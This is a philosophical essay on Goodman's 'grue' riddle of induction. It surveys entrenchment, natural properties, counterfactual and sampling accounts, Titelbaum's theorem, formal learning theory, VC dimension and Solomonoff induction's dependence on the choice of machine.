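The hypothesis that all emeralds are green also has an overhypothesis of this kind, that every sort of gemstone is uniform in colour. (Real gemstones are more varied, but suppose it were true of all those examined.) This would help to explain why a few green emeralds seem to be enough to support the hypothesis. But the same gemstones also support the overhypothesis that every sort is uniform with respect to grue, bleen and similar predicates for the other colours. Goodman has to reject that one because its predicates are poorly entrenched, so he still needs entrenchment even if overhypotheses can strengthen a projection.

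Entrenchment describes ordinary practice well, but it is unclear why past use should be a guide to stones that nobody has seen. If t is still in the future, every successful prediction made with "green" would have been equally successful with "grue". If our ancestors had projected "grue", Goodman's rule would now favour it. Goodman accepted this kind of consequence. He held that categories are right because they have become entrenched, not the other way round. This fits his view that we justify rules of induction by their agreement with practice, but it gives no reason to think that the practice will succeed.

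In the history of science, too, the newer word has sometimes been the better one. Titelbaum considers a chemist in the late eighteenth century, when Lavoisier had just introduced "oxygen" as part of a theory meant to replace the phlogiston theory. "Phlogiston" had the longer record, but the chemist could not use that to work out which word belonged in the better theory. Goodman could reply that experiments eventually refuted the phlogiston hypotheses, which left no conflict to resolve by entrenchment. That reply doesn't help a chemist who has to choose before the experiments are finished.

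Kripke's sceptic would raise a more basic problem. To count past projections of "green", we must know that people who used the word meant green rather than grue. If t has not yet passed, everything they have examined and called green was also grue.

### Similarity and natural properties

Quine proposed in 1969 that projectible predicates are those that stand for *kinds*, meaning groups of things that are really alike. Two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one, even if the green one and the blue one are both grue. People expect similar things to behave similarly.

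Kinds are surprisingly hard to define in terms of similarity. One proposal counts a set as a kind if its members are all more similar to one another than any outsider is to at least one of them. Goodman found a counterexample, the set of everything that is red and round, red and wooden, or round and wooden. Any two members share a feature. A red thing that is neither round nor wooden is outside the set and may have nothing in common with a member that is blue, round and wooden. The set therefore passes the test, although nobody would call it a kind.

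Quine concluded that the sense of similarity is more basic than any definition of it. In a passage that Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces, he describes this sense as an animal endowment and, in so far as it fits the regularities of nature, "presumably an evolutionary product of natural selection". People later revise it, and eventually they judge similarity by scientific theory. The revisions matter because some groupings that seem natural depend more on human bodies than on the things grouped. Titelbaum gives the example of "odourless", since the chemicals that people can smell have almost no scientific unity.

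Natural selection may explain why people find green things alike, but it has worked only on past cases. Before t, animals that expected edible leaves to be green and animals that expected them to be grue would have eaten the same leaves and left equally many offspring. (A brain that switched its expectations at t might need extra machinery, but that is an argument from simplicity.) Quine also relied on Darwin's theory to explain why induction works, although the evidence for that theory is itself inductive. He accepted this circularity because he thought philosophy had no firmer starting point than science.

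The American philosopher David Lewis thought the difference between green and grue lies in the world rather than in the people who describe it. He held that a small number of properties are *natural*, and described them as properties that "ground the objective resemblances and the causal powers of things" (quoted in Sider 2022, *Dasgupta's Detonation*). There are just enough perfectly natural properties to describe everything completely without repetition. Green is not one of these, but naturalness comes in degrees, and green is much more natural than grue. On this view, "green" is projectible because green things share something that they would still share if nobody had ever spoken a language.

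Shamik Dasgupta pointed out in 2018 that this needs another claim, that people *ought* to reason in terms of natural properties. Someone could invent "shmatural" properties, which include grue and bleen but not green and blue, and "shmvalue", a kind of value that reasoning in terms of shmatural properties has. It is not enough to answer that "ought" just requires reasoning with natural properties, because that seems to make the matter depend on how people happen to use a word.

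Sider agrees that Lewis's view needs the claim about value, but denies that an alternative meaning always makes a question less objective. Whether a drink made with apple liqueur counts as a martini does seem to be a matter of choice, since we could easily have used "martini" more strictly. But suppose there is exactly one atom of lithium on Mars. If someone used "lithium" for all lithium except that atom, "there is lithium on Mars" would be false in her language, but whether there is lithium on Mars would still be an objective matter.

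That seems right about lithium. But it is hard to say which alternative meanings matter without appealing to naturalness again. In earlier work, Sider compared meanings by how well they carve nature at its joints, which is very close to the idea Dasgupta was questioning.

### What the emeralds would have been if nobody had examined them

Suppose a man has seen many lobsters, all cooked and all red. He should not expect the lobsters in the sea to be red if he knows that the ones he saw would not have been red uncooked. The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson used this kind of consideration against grue in 1975. Take a green emerald that someone has examined. If nobody had examined it, it would still have been green. It would therefore not have been grue, because an unexamined thing has to be blue to be grue. Jackson's condition is that we should not project a property from a sample to things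 outside it if we know that the sampled things would have lacked the property had they not been in the sample. (The same condition would stop us from projecting the good behaviour of someone who behaves well only because others are watching.)

This does not use the definitions that Goodman had reversed. Critics replied that a defender of grue can reverse the counterfactuals instead, by claiming that if nobody had examined the emerald, it would still have been *grue*, and so would have been blue. *Counterfactuals and Grue* (Warren, 2021) distinguishes two ways to understand that reply.

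On one reading, the defender of grue disagrees with everyone else about how the world works, because she believes that an emerald's colour depends on whether someone has examined it. Adina Roskies argued in 2008 that Jackson cannot claim to know that colour does not depend on examination without begging the question. Warren answers that we know this from a general theory of the natural world, which people reached by looking for the best explanation of a very wide range of observations. Using that theory to assess one inference about emeralds is not circular. Warren accepts that the theory itself eventually needs a defence. Someone who thinks Goodman's problem applies to every law of nature will want that defence first, because each law in the theory also has grue-like rivals.

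Dorst has developed the other reading, on which the disagreement is about similarity. Philosophers usually hold that "if nobody had examined this emerald, it would have been green" is true when the emerald is green in the possible worlds where nobody examined it that are most similar to ours. The defender of grue might agree about all the physical facts but insist that worlds in which the emerald is blue are more similar to ours. Warren replies that the defender then no longer means what other people mean by "similar" or "would", and so is talking about something else.

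Warren adds that the new way of speaking has practical disadvantages. Let t be the start of 2020. A defender of grue who reasons this way concludes that an emerald first observed after that date is blue, then looks at it and sees that it is green. This is a good reason to give up a version of grue whose date has passed. It is a weaker reason to give up one whose date is 2050, because until then its users will have had exactly the same successes as everyone else. Warren's warning that they can expect many false beliefs is surely correct, but it is itself a prediction about the future.

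Thorn and Schurz think that something like Jackson's condition is necessary for projection, but show that it is not sufficient. The jeweller's predicate meets the condition, because an emerald that satisfies the predicate by fitting one of the ten precise descriptions would still have fitted that description if nobody had examined the emerald.

Thorn and Schurz also consider Wolfgang Freitag's 2016 proposal that we should not project "grue", because we know that the examined emeralds are grue only by relying on the fact that they were examined before t, which we know is not true of the others. This diagnosis depends on how people find things out. Thorn and Schurz imagine Tamara, whose sensor detects whether a stone is grue but not whether it is green. She tests some emeralds without knowing the date and finds that they are all grue. Later she learns that she tested them before t, and works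 out that they are green. Her evidence for "green", rather than for "grue", relies on the time of examination. By Freitag's rule she should therefore project "grue", but surely she should expect green emeralds like everyone else.

Their own solution is to ask which predictions are reliable under good sampling conditions. They require a random sample and *domain stability*, meaning roughly that an object's intrinsic properties do not depend on which objects are in the sample. Suppose 900 of 1,000 stones are green and 100 are blue, and someone examines a random 100 of them by t. About 90 of these will be green and 10 blue. The green ones are grue, so about 90% of the sample is green and about 90% is grue. Among the other 900 stones, about 810 are green and only the 90 or so blue ones are grue. Predicting that 90% of the remaining stones are green is about right, but predicting that 90% of them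 are grue is wrong by about 80 percentage points.

This gives a clear sense in which green is better than grue, and it doesn't require green to be a perfectly natural property. Thorn and Schurz do find, though, that natural properties are a more reliable basis for prediction when the sample is small. But the result depends on sampling not changing a stone's colour. Neth's defender of grue would deny this, because she thinks that grueness is what stays the same. We cannot prove her wrong from the hundred stones in the sample, because we cannot observe what colour they would have been if nobody had picked them.

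### Titelbaum's theorem

All these proposals use something besides the examined emeralds. Titelbaum proves that this is unavoidable for any account on which evidence *objectively* favours one hypothesis over another, meaning that the relation holds whoever has the evidence and whatever language they speak. Write f(h₁, h₂, e) for "evidence e favours hypothesis h₁ over hypothesis h₂". A defender of such a relation should accept that

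- e never favours h₁ over h₂ and also h₂ over h₁;
- translating the hypotheses and the evidence into another language makes no difference; and
- e sometimes favours one hypothesis over another when e, h₁ and h₂ are logically independent, so that any combination of true and false is possible among them. Titelbaum calls this *substantivity*.

Suppose the relation also treats all predicates alike, so that if swapping some predicates exchanges h₁ and h₂ but leaves the evidence e unchanged, e favours neither hypothesis. This condition applies only to languages that can express whatever matters to the case and whose basic sentences are logically independent. Titelbaum also assumes that we can always extend a language with another independent property, such as another decimal place of an object's mass. The theorem is that substantivity and the equal treatment of predicates are inconsistent.

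Suppose a thousand emeralds have been green, and we want to compare the hypotheses that the next one is green and that it is blue. It could also be red or yellow. Let P mean that the next emerald is green or red, and let Q mean that it is blue or red. "The next emerald is green" becomes "P and not Q", and "the next emerald is blue" becomes "Q and not P". A red emerald would make both P and Q true, and a yellow one would make both false, so P and Q can express everything the colour words could about the next emerald. We describe the thousand examined emeralds with other predicates, so swapping P and Q exchanges the two hypotheses and leaves the evidence unchanged. If the relation between evidence and hypothesis treats predicates alike, a thousand green emeralds do not favour the next one being green over its being blue.

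Titelbaum's proof shows how to construct a language of this kind for any evidence and hypotheses that are logically independent. It also covers many pairs of hypotheses that exclude each other, as these two do. The languages have only finitely many names and predicates and no word for "all", but we can still express a generalisation about a finite collection of emeralds by listing them.

The obvious objections are that "green or red" is not a proper property, and that my language obscures the fact that the next emerald would share a colour with the others. Both seem fair, but anyone who makes them already assumes that sharing a colour counts for more than sharing some property defined from P and Q, which they did not learn from the thousand emeralds.

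Titelbaum argues that we can't work out from the evidence alone which properties are special. He imagines a man called Pedro, who accepts Lewis's view and wants to know which of two hypotheses his evidence favours. Pedro first needs the list of natural properties. Since the list is a matter of fact about the world, he has to find out which list his evidence favours, and he needs the list to do that. Trying to settle the list and the hypotheses together, by looking for the simplest theory or the best explanation, doesn't help. Any such procedure maps evidence and a pair of hypotheses to a verdict, so the theorem applies to the whole procedure.

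Pedro also cannot avoid the problem by adjusting his list and his verdicts to each other until they agree, which is how Goodman thought people justify rules of induction. Either the result depends on which list he starts with, or every starting list leads to the same result, in which case the procedure itself must favour some properties over others.

Titelbaum sees three possible responses. The first is that people can know which properties are special without any evidence. This is hard to believe when their opinions have changed so much, as they did about motion above and below the moon. The second is that evidence objectively favours some hypotheses but nobody can tell which. Titelbaum objects that the followers of Copernicus could tell that the evidence favoured their astronomy, even though they were badly wrong about its fundamental properties. The third, which Titelbaum prefers, is that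 what the evidence favours depends partly on something about the person who has it, such as their language or prior. The drawback is that two people with the same evidence may reasonably disagree.

In the earlier example, the woman favoured "green" through her priors, giving it half of the probability and dividing the rest among its rivals. Carnap favours it through his choice of simple properties, and Swinburne through what people can recognise without knowing the date. Goodman relies on the history of predictions, Quine on an inherited sense of similarity, and Lewis on an objective ranking of properties. Jackson relies on knowledge of what the stones would have been like if nobody had examined them, and Thorn and Schurz rely on assumptions about sampling.

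Facts about human language and perception are fairly easy to discover, but it is hard to see why a stone still in the ground should conform to them. Facts about which properties are natural, or about what sampling leaves unchanged, would give us a reason to expect the stone to be green. But people learned most of what they know about minerals and light by induction, and to do that they had to project some predicates and not others.

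## Choosing the inference method that reaches the truth

Formal learning theory approaches the riddle by comparing *methods*, which are instructions for what to conjecture after each possible run of observations, and asking which of them lead to the truth. It does this without sorting predicates into good and bad ones. Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold developed the theory in the 1960s. As William James put it, "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer, and their theory did not require anyone to know when that had happened.

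Oliver Schulte's *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry* (2001) applied the theory to emeralds. Suppose the woman who examines them one at a time assumes that either all emeralds are green or, for some number t, all are grue(t). Each hypothesis describes one possible world, an endless sequence of colours. A method is *reliable* if, in every one of these worlds, she eventually conjectures the true hypothesis if she follows it, and never gives that hypothesis up.

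### The natural rule and the gruesome rule

Under the natural rule, she conjectures "green" as long as every emerald has been green. If the first blue one turns up after n green ones, she switches to grue(n). Under the gruesome rule, she conjectures grue(n) after n green emeralds, which means she expects the next one to be blue. If it is green, she moves to grue(n+1).

In the world where grue(3) is true, she conjectures "green" three times if she follows the natural rule. The fourth emerald is blue, so she switches to grue(3), which must be right because in no other world is the fourth emerald the first blue one. If she follows the gruesome rule, she conjectures grue(1), then grue(2), then grue(3), and doesn't change her conjecture again.

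| True hypothesis | Natural rule: right for good from | Changes of mind | Gruesome rule: right for good from | Changes of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Green" | emerald 1 | 0 | never | no limit |
| grue(1) | emerald 2 | 1 | emerald 1 | 0 |
| grue(3) | emerald 4 | 1 | emerald 3 | 2 |
| grue(1000) | emerald 1001 | 1 | emerald 1000 | 999 |

If she follows the gruesome rule, she reaches the truth one emerald sooner in every grue world. But if all emeralds are green, the rule will never lead her to conjecture that they are, however many she examines. Only the natural rule is therefore reliable. Schulte (2005), in *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference*, stresses that this comparison assumes nothing against grue hypotheses, since finding the truth in a grue world counts as much as finding it in the green one.

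### Counting changes of mind

Reliability alone does not single out the natural rule, because many odd methods are also reliable. An inquirer could conjecture grue(1000) until the evidence refutes it and then follow the natural rule, or she could conjecture nothing until she has seen a million emeralds. Hans Reichenbach defended induction by its success in the long run, but critics have long objected that such success is compatible with any behaviour in the short run.

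In *Means-Ends Epistemology*, Schulte (2001) answers by adding two aims: to reach the truth quickly and to retract as few conjectures as possible along the way. Retractions can be expensive, and Thomas Kuhn gave the cost of retraining and retooling a scientific community as one reason scientists hold on to a theory in trouble.

No reliable method can rule out retractions altogether. If emeralds keep turning out green, the inquirer must at some point conjecture "green", or she would miss the truth in the all-green world. The next emerald may then be blue, and she would have to change her mind. The lowest possible maximum is therefore one change of mind, and the natural rule achieves it.

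Now suppose she has seen ten green emeralds and conjectures grue(1000). The emeralds may still be green past the thousandth, which would refute her conjecture. If green ones keep appearing, she must eventually conjecture "green", and a blue one may then force her to change her mind again. The same can happen with any grue hypothesis, so every reliable method that projects such a hypothesis from a run of green emeralds risks at least two changes of mind.

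This leaves the natural rule and its more hesitant variants, which have her wait before she conjectures "green". Waiting never gets her to the truth sooner, and it delays her in the all-green world. The natural rule is therefore the only reliable method that minimizes the maximum number of retractions and that no other reliable method beats for speed. Schulte credits Kevin Kelly with first noticing that counting retractions rules out the grue conjectures.

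The result holds only if there is no last possible switching date. If she knew that no switch could come after emerald 1000, then starting with grue(1000) would also risk only one change of mind, because emerald 1001 would settle the question. Schulte shows that "green" and the grue hypothesis with the last date then tie for best. If she cared more about avoiding retractions than about speed, she would wait for emerald 1001 and never have to retract anything.

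The argument also depends on judging methods by their worst-case number of retractions. Someone who thinks grue(1000) very probable should *expect* fewer retractions if she starts by conjecturing it, since she will probably need none. Schulte's criterion doesn't take into account how probable each world is, so it needs no priors.

Schulte's argument gives a reason to adopt one policy of conjecture over another, given certain aims. It doesn't make it any more likely that the next emerald is green, and Schulte grants the sceptic that the next one could be blue, however many green ones have come before. This is less than most people want from a solution to Goodman's riddle, but it doesn't rely on past predictions or on a ranking of properties.

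### Why the vocabulary makes no difference

If the woman had grown up with the words "grue" and "bleen", with t = 3, she would describe the all-green world as three grue emeralds followed by bleen ones for ever. She would describe the grue(3) world as an unbroken run of grue, so grue(3) would look to her like the uniform hypothesis.

But the argument depended on how the worlds branch, not on uniformity. However long the emeralds have followed the all-green sequence, some worlds always agree with it so far and depart from it later. Once a blue emerald appears, only one world is left. So the evidence can prove any grue hypothesis that is true, but it can never prove "green". This makes "green" the better conjecture to start from, because if it is false, the first blue emerald will reveal which hypothesis is right.

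Translating the hypotheses into the grue language does not change where the sequences branch. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) observes, speakers of that language would agree that the natural rule is the one to follow, and would only word its first conjecture differently, as "the first three emeralds are grue and the rest are bleen".

Schulte's comparison is compatible with Titelbaum's theorem that no relation that treats predicates alike can favour one such hypothesis over another. The theorem concerns a relation between evidence and two hypotheses. Schulte's comparison also uses the list of possible worlds, and the difference between green and grue comes from that list.

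### Chart's objection

In 2000 David Chart constructed a different list of hypotheses, for which the same reasoning favours grue. The list includes "gruegr" hypotheses, under which emeralds are green up to some point, then blue for a while, then green ever after.

We can build a simple list of this kind from the original one by swapping green and blue for all emeralds after the thousandth in every world. The all-green world becomes the grue(1000) world, and vice versa. Every other world now has a stretch of blue emeralds with green ones before and after it.

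Suppose again that the first ten emeralds are green. If she conjectures grue(1000), she will change her mind at most once, because she can work out exactly which world she is in from the first emerald that doesn't fit. If she conjectures "green" instead, emerald 1001 may be blue. If the blue emeralds continue, she must eventually switch to grue(1000), and a later green emerald may force a second change. The efficient conjecture is therefore now grue(1000), even though she has seen the same ten emeralds as before.

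Schulte, in *What To Believe and What To Take Seriously*, accepts that Chart's construction is correct. He replies that his theory addresses only how to choose a hypothesis from a given list, which is a separate problem from deciding which hypotheses to take seriously enough to list. He had used "green" and the grue hypotheses because Goodman used them, and he thinks Chart's example proves that the method has no bias towards the language of green and blue. Chart concluded that the theory does not resolve Goodman's problem, and Schulte answers that this depends on what one takes the problem to be.

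I think Chart makes the stronger case in this exchange. Most people who ask why they should expect green emeralds want to know what is wrong with expecting grue ones, and the reply "it depends which worlds you consider possible" leaves them to answer much of that question themselves.

One could put more worlds on the list. Schulte considers allowing any sequence with up to n switches between green and blue, and finds that the efficient methods again start with "green" and need at most n changes of mind. But this result depends on how switches are counted. Someone who speaks of "grue" and "bleen", with t = 1000, and allows at most one switch between *those* will end up with the reversed list above. For any one list, the same methods are efficient for both speakers, but the theory doesn't determine which list to use.

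Allowing even more switches doesn't help either. In Hypergrue, a version Kelly devised, a first switch at stage t allows up to t more. Reliable methods exist for this problem, but none has a fixed maximum number of retractions, so we can no longer choose among them by keeping that maximum low.

### Statistical learning theory

Statistical learning theory is a separate body of work with roots in computer science and statistics. Its standard of success is how often the rule a method selects will be wrong about new cases, rather than whether the method eventually finds the exact truth. Gilbert Harman introduced this standard to philosophers and developed it with Sanjeev Kulkarni in *Reliable Reasoning* (2007), which treats the problem of induction as a question about the reliability of methods. If any rule is allowed, fitting the data is no guide to new cases, so a learner has to choose from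 a restricted set of rules.

The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, or *VC dimension*, is one measure of how restricted a set of rules is. The set *shatters* a group of cases if it contains a matching rule for every possible way of labelling them. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the set can shatter.

The set of rules of the form "green up to t, blue after" has VC dimension 1. It shatters a single emerald, say the fifth, because grue(3) makes it blue and grue(8) makes it green. It cannot shatter any two emeralds, because no rule switches from blue back to green. For the fifth and ninth emeralds, for example, the rules can give green and green, green and blue, or blue and blue, but not blue and then green. Adding "all emeralds are green" to the set doesn't change its VC dimension. The set of all possible colour sequences shatters any number of emeralds, so its VC dimension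 is infinite.

Daniel Steel's preprint *Mind changes and testability* shows that the two theories agree on a class of problems that includes Goodman's riddle. For these problems, a reliable method minimises the maximum number of mind changes if and only if it always selects a hypothesis from the set with the lowest VC dimension that still fits the data. A set that contains only "green" has dimension 0, because a single rule cannot give the same emerald two colours. So an investigator should stay with "green" until a blue emerald refutes it, and only then turn to the grue hypotheses. Steel's *Testability and Ockham's Razor* (2009) connects this with Karl Popper's view that scientists should prefer theories that are easier to test.

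Despite this agreement, VC dimension does not pick out "green" by itself. A set that contains only grue(1000) also has dimension 0. Chart's problem arises again, because someone has to decide which hypothesis goes in the first set and which go in the larger one.

### The guarantee and the sample

A theorem establishes that if a set of rules has a finite VC dimension, each rule's error rate in a large enough sample will probably be close to its error rate on new cases. A low VC dimension is valuable because it reduces the sample size needed.

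Suppose there are 2,000 numbered emeralds and grue(1000) is true. Someone picks a number at random a hundred times, with repeats allowed, and looks at those emeralds. She then chooses any rule of the form "green up to t, blue after" that fits what she saw. Her rule can be wrong about 5% or more of the emeralds only if she saw none of the last hundred green ones or none of the first hundred blue ones. Each of these groups is 5% of the total, so the chance of missing a given group entirely is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The probability that her rule is wrong about fewer than 5% of the emeralds is therefore nearly 99%.

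The theorem assumes that new cases come from the same probability distribution as the sample. Goodman's sample breaks this assumption because every emerald in it comes from before t. Emeralds 1 to 1000 fit "green" and grue(1000) equally well, and one of these hypotheses may be wrong about every remaining emerald. The guarantee still applies to further draws from the first thousand, but the colors of those emeralds are already known.

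We could assume that each emerald's colour, early or late, is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. The guarantee would then cover the later stones, but mostly because this assumption, which is a model in Sober's sense, already makes an abrupt change from all green to all blue at t extremely improbable.

VC dimension is also a poor guide to how well modern neural networks generalize, even with random samples. According to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), the theory seems unable to explain how deep networks do well on new cases. These networks can often fit almost any labelling of their training data, so a bound based on VC dimension guarantees very little about their accuracy on new cases.

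### What a long-run guarantee leaves out

Under Schulte's original list of worlds, the natural rule is certain to reach the truth eventually, but nobody can say when. For every N, the "green" and grue(N) worlds produce the same first N observations, so after N green emeralds any method yields the same conjecture in both worlds and must be wrong in at least one. *Modes of Convergence to the Truth* (Lin 2022) describes the same limit for the question whether all ravens are black. Even if any non-black raven is sure to turn up eventually, no method can guarantee the truth by a fixed sample size.

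Lin's main concern is a harder version, in which non-black ravens might stay hidden forever. No method is reliable in this version, because two worlds can produce the same observations forever and still differ about ravens nobody sees. The rival hypothesis that emeralds are green only if someone examines them creates the same difficulty. Schulte sets such cases aside by counting a generalisation as correct if it is right about every emerald that anyone examines. Lin instead looks for a weaker standard of success that people can meet and that still favours generalising.

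Counting changes of mind also treats every change as equally harmful. This hardly matters for emeralds, since a wrong conjecture about their colour does little harm. But a forager might conjecture that all mushrooms of a certain kind are edible until one poisons her. She too changes her mind at most once, so her method is efficient by the theory's standard. (Bounds on the total error of Bayesian mixtures have a similar limitation when they count all mistakes equally.) The guarantee that she will settle on the truth also assumes an endless sequence of observations, so it is little help to her if the first poisonous mushroom kills her.

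## Simplicity priors and their dependence on language

Chart objected to Schulte that the efficient conjecture depends on which worlds an inquirer lists as possible. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published a method of prediction that lists every sequence a computer could produce and gives more weight to sequences with shorter descriptions. "All emeralds are green" seems to have a shorter description than "the first thousand emeralds are green and the rest are blue". If that difference is real, it could justify the head start the woman gave "green" in case (b).

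### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff's method works on strings of bits. If 1 stands for a green emerald and 0 for a blue one, a thousand green emeralds make a string of a thousand ones. A hypothesis is a computer program that prints a string of bits. If its output has matched every emerald so far, the next bit it prints is its prediction for the next emerald.

The programs run on a Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The British mathematician Alan Turing described these machines in 1936. Some of them are *universal*, meaning that they can imitate any other Turing machine when given its description, so a single universal machine can run every program. Solomonoff's theory uses a universal machine that reads its program from left to right and prints one bit at a time without erasing any.

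Each program gets a weight of 2^−L, where L is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, derive these weights by treating all strings of a given length as equally probable, an assumption that seems unrelated to simplicity. Suppose we know only that some program of at most 100 bits produces our observations, and we give every 100-bit string the same probability. If a program is 90 bits long, we can add any 10 bits to the end without changing what it prints, so 2^10 of the strings contain that program. A program that is 100 bits long appears only once. The shorter program therefore gets 1,024 times the probability of the longer one.

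The probability of seeing a string x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^−length(p), summed over every program p that prints x or a continuation of x,

where we count each program without its unused bits. M(x) is also the chance that the machine prints x if someone writes its program by tossing a coin for each bit. To predict the next emerald, we drop every program that has printed a wrong bit and work out what share of the remaining weight belongs to programs that print 1 next.

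Suppose the first ten emeralds are green and only two programs survive. One has 5 bits and prints ones for ever. The other has 12 bits and prints ten ones followed by zeros. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/4096, so the odds are 128 to 1 and the next emerald has a probability of 128/129, or about 0.992, of being green. In reality infinitely many programs survive, but the calculation works in the same way. It is the updating of case (b) with a *simplicity prior*, which gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions, instead of priors that the woman chose herself. (Some programs stop printing at some point, so the probabilities of green and blue can add up to slightly less than 1. Rescaling them solves this.)

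Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* explains why this makes prediction possible. If every history of emerald colours were equally probable, the colours so far would give no information about the next one. Solomonoff's method instead uses coin tosses to choose the program that prints the history. A short program can print a long history only if that history follows some rule, so regular histories become much more probable than irregular ones.

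The method also covers hypotheses that nobody has thought of. Case (b) excluded emeralds that alternate between green and blue, but some program prints that sequence, so the sum includes it. The sum leaves out only sequences that no program could print.

### What a date costs

The *Kolmogorov complexity* K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on the chosen universal machine. The Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed it in 1965, independently of Solomonoff. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a short program can print it with a loop. A string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because it contains no pattern that would make the program shorter than the string.

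On an ordinary machine, the program for "green" is "print 1 forever", and the program for grue(t) is "print t ones, then print 0 forever". The second program is longer by about K(t) bits plus a constant, because it must specify t and include a fixed-length instruction for counting and switching. Any program for grue(t) must be at least about K(t) bits long, because t can be recovered from its output by counting the ones.

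The number of bits t adds to a program depends on how easily we can describe t, and a larger number can have a shorter description. For example, 982,093 has no obvious pattern, so a program that contains it has to spell out all 20 bits of its binary form, 11101111110001001101. The larger number 1,048,576 is 2^20, so a program can specify it with just the exponent 20, which is 10100 in binary, and an instruction to raise 2 to that power. If the instruction takes 5 bits, the whole description takes 10.

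The table extends the comparison to much later dates. It leaves out the constant number of bits that switching adds and the few bits that mark where a number ends. The last column gives the odds implied by the woman's priors in case (b).

| Switch after emerald number | Bits to describe the number | Odds of "green" to this rival, simplicity prior | Same odds in case (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^20 | 10 | about 1,000 to 1 | 2^1,048,576 to 1 |
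| 982,093 | 20 | about 1,000,000 to 1 | 2^982,093 to 1 |
| 2^1000 | 15 | about 33,000 to 1 | 2^(2^1000) to 1 |
| a patternless number of 1,000 bits | 1,000 | 2^1000 to 1 | more than 2^(2^999) to 1 |

A simplicity prior thus gives late switches much more probability than the woman did, since she halved the prior for each additional emerald before the switch. Under Solomonoff's prior, a switch after emerald 2^1000 is more probable than one after emerald 982,093, although nobody will ever examine 2^1000 emeralds.

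### After n green emeralds

The cost of a date also determines how strongly the method predicts green after a long run of green emeralds. Write 1^n for a string of n ones. Rathmanner and Hutter give the result

M(0 | 1^n) ≈ 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor.

The left side is the predicted chance that the next emerald is blue after n green ones. A program predicts blue at that point only if it prints exactly n ones before its first zero, so it must encode n. The shortest such program is about K(n) bits longer than "print 1 forever", so its share of the weight is smaller by a factor of about 2^K(n). Longer programs with the same output add weight, but they change the answer by at most a constant factor.

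For most n, describing n takes slightly more than log₂ n bits, so the chance of a blue emerald falls a little faster than 1/n. After a thousand green emeralds, the chance is something like one in several thousand, compared with about one in 10^301 in case (b), where it fell roughly as 2^−n.

The probability doesn't fall smoothly, either. A blue emerald is more probable after 1,000,000 green ones than after 982,093, because a million is easier to describe. This seems odd, since nothing about emeralds makes them more likely to change colour at a round number. Rathmanner and Hutter defend it by pointing out that simple numbers turn up more often than others in nature and technology. The cells of an early embryo double in number at each division, and many plants have petal counts that follow a simple mathematical rule. Rathmanner and Hutter add that the chance of a blue emerald remains tiny even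 at the peaks, and that a person who has lost count of the emeralds would average over many possible counts, which smooths the peaks out.

Over an endless run of green emeralds, the predicted chances of blue add up to a finite total (a case of Solomonoff's error bound), so confidence that the *next* stone is green approaches certainty. Confidence that *every* later stone is green grows far more slowly, because however many emeralds the woman has examined, enormous numbers with short descriptions remain as possible switch points. By the table's figures, her odds against a switch after emerald 2^1000 start at 33,000 to 1, ignoring the constant, and stay there for as long as anyone could keep examining emeralds.

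### A machine built for grue

All these figures assume an ordinary machine, which can print ones for ever without using a counter. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, illustrates the advantage with Python, where a program that prints zeros for ever takes two lines and one that prints ten zeros followed by ones takes six. But the lengths depend on which operations are basic in the language, and the ranking reverses on what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine.

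Such a machine is easy to describe. Let U be an ordinary universal machine, and let G run every program exactly as U does, except that G flips every output bit after the thousandth. G is also universal, because a programmer can get any string from G by writing the program that makes U print that string with every bit after the thousandth flipped.

On G, the short program "print 1 for ever" produces a thousand ones followed by zeros, which is grue(1000). A program that prints only ones has to count to a thousand and then switch. The program for green on G is therefore exactly as long as the program for grue(1000) on U, and the program for grue(1000) on G is exactly as long as the program for green on U.

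If one woman uses U and another uses G, they make identical predictions about the first thousand emeralds. After a thousand green ones, the woman using U is nearly certain that the next will be green, and the woman using G is equally certain that it will be blue. Both women have applied Solomonoff's method correctly. This is Goodman's symmetry between "green" and "grue", with programs in place of definitions.

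### The invariance theorem

Solomonoff and Kolmogorov knew that complexity depends on the machine, and both relied on a theorem that limits how much. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

Because U is universal, it can run a program that imitates V. Putting that program in front of any program for V gives a program for U with the same output. The shortest description of a string on U is therefore longer than the shortest on V by at most the length of the imitating program. The same argument works with the machines swapped, so the two lengths differ by at most a constant that depends on the machines but not on the string.

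For U and G, the imitating program is "run the rest, and reverse every bit after the thousandth". Suppose this takes 40 bits, 10 for the number 1000 and 30 for everything else. Then a hypothesis can be at most 40 bits longer on one machine than on the other, so its prior can differ by at most a factor of 2^40, about a trillion. Evidence can overcome even a factor this large. If emerald 1001 is green, it refutes grue(1000) at once, and the woman with G will soon expect green emeralds like everyone else.

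Before emerald 1001, however, the two hypotheses fit the observations equally well, so the odds between them stay where the choice of machine set them. The constant measures program length in bits, not how many emeralds someone has to wait for. Suppose another woman's machine reverses its output after emerald 2^1000. By the same reckoning, describing that machine on U takes only 45 bits. Yet she and the woman with U will agree about every emerald that anyone ever digs up, and each will be confident that the other is wrong about later ones.

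If we fix two machines before collecting data, their predictions will normally converge as the data grow, but if we fix the data first, someone can find a machine that supports almost any prediction. *The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) proves a version of this: for any finite data and any finite set of hypotheses that fit them, a suitable language will make the hypotheses as long or short relative to one another as we like. We can't avoid the problem by choosing the simplest language, because each language is the simplest by its own measure, under which every other language needs a program to imitate it.

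### Natural machines

Rathmanner and Hutter accept that the choice of machine is an unsolved problem but think it does little harm. They would exclude machines with a strong built-in bias. For example, an engineer could build a machine with a long, complicated string stored in its hardware, so that a one-bit program prints the string. An ordinary machine would need a long program to imitate this one, because the program would have to include the string. Rathmanner and Hutter therefore suggest counting a machine as *natural* if a short program can imitate it on some agreed reference machine.

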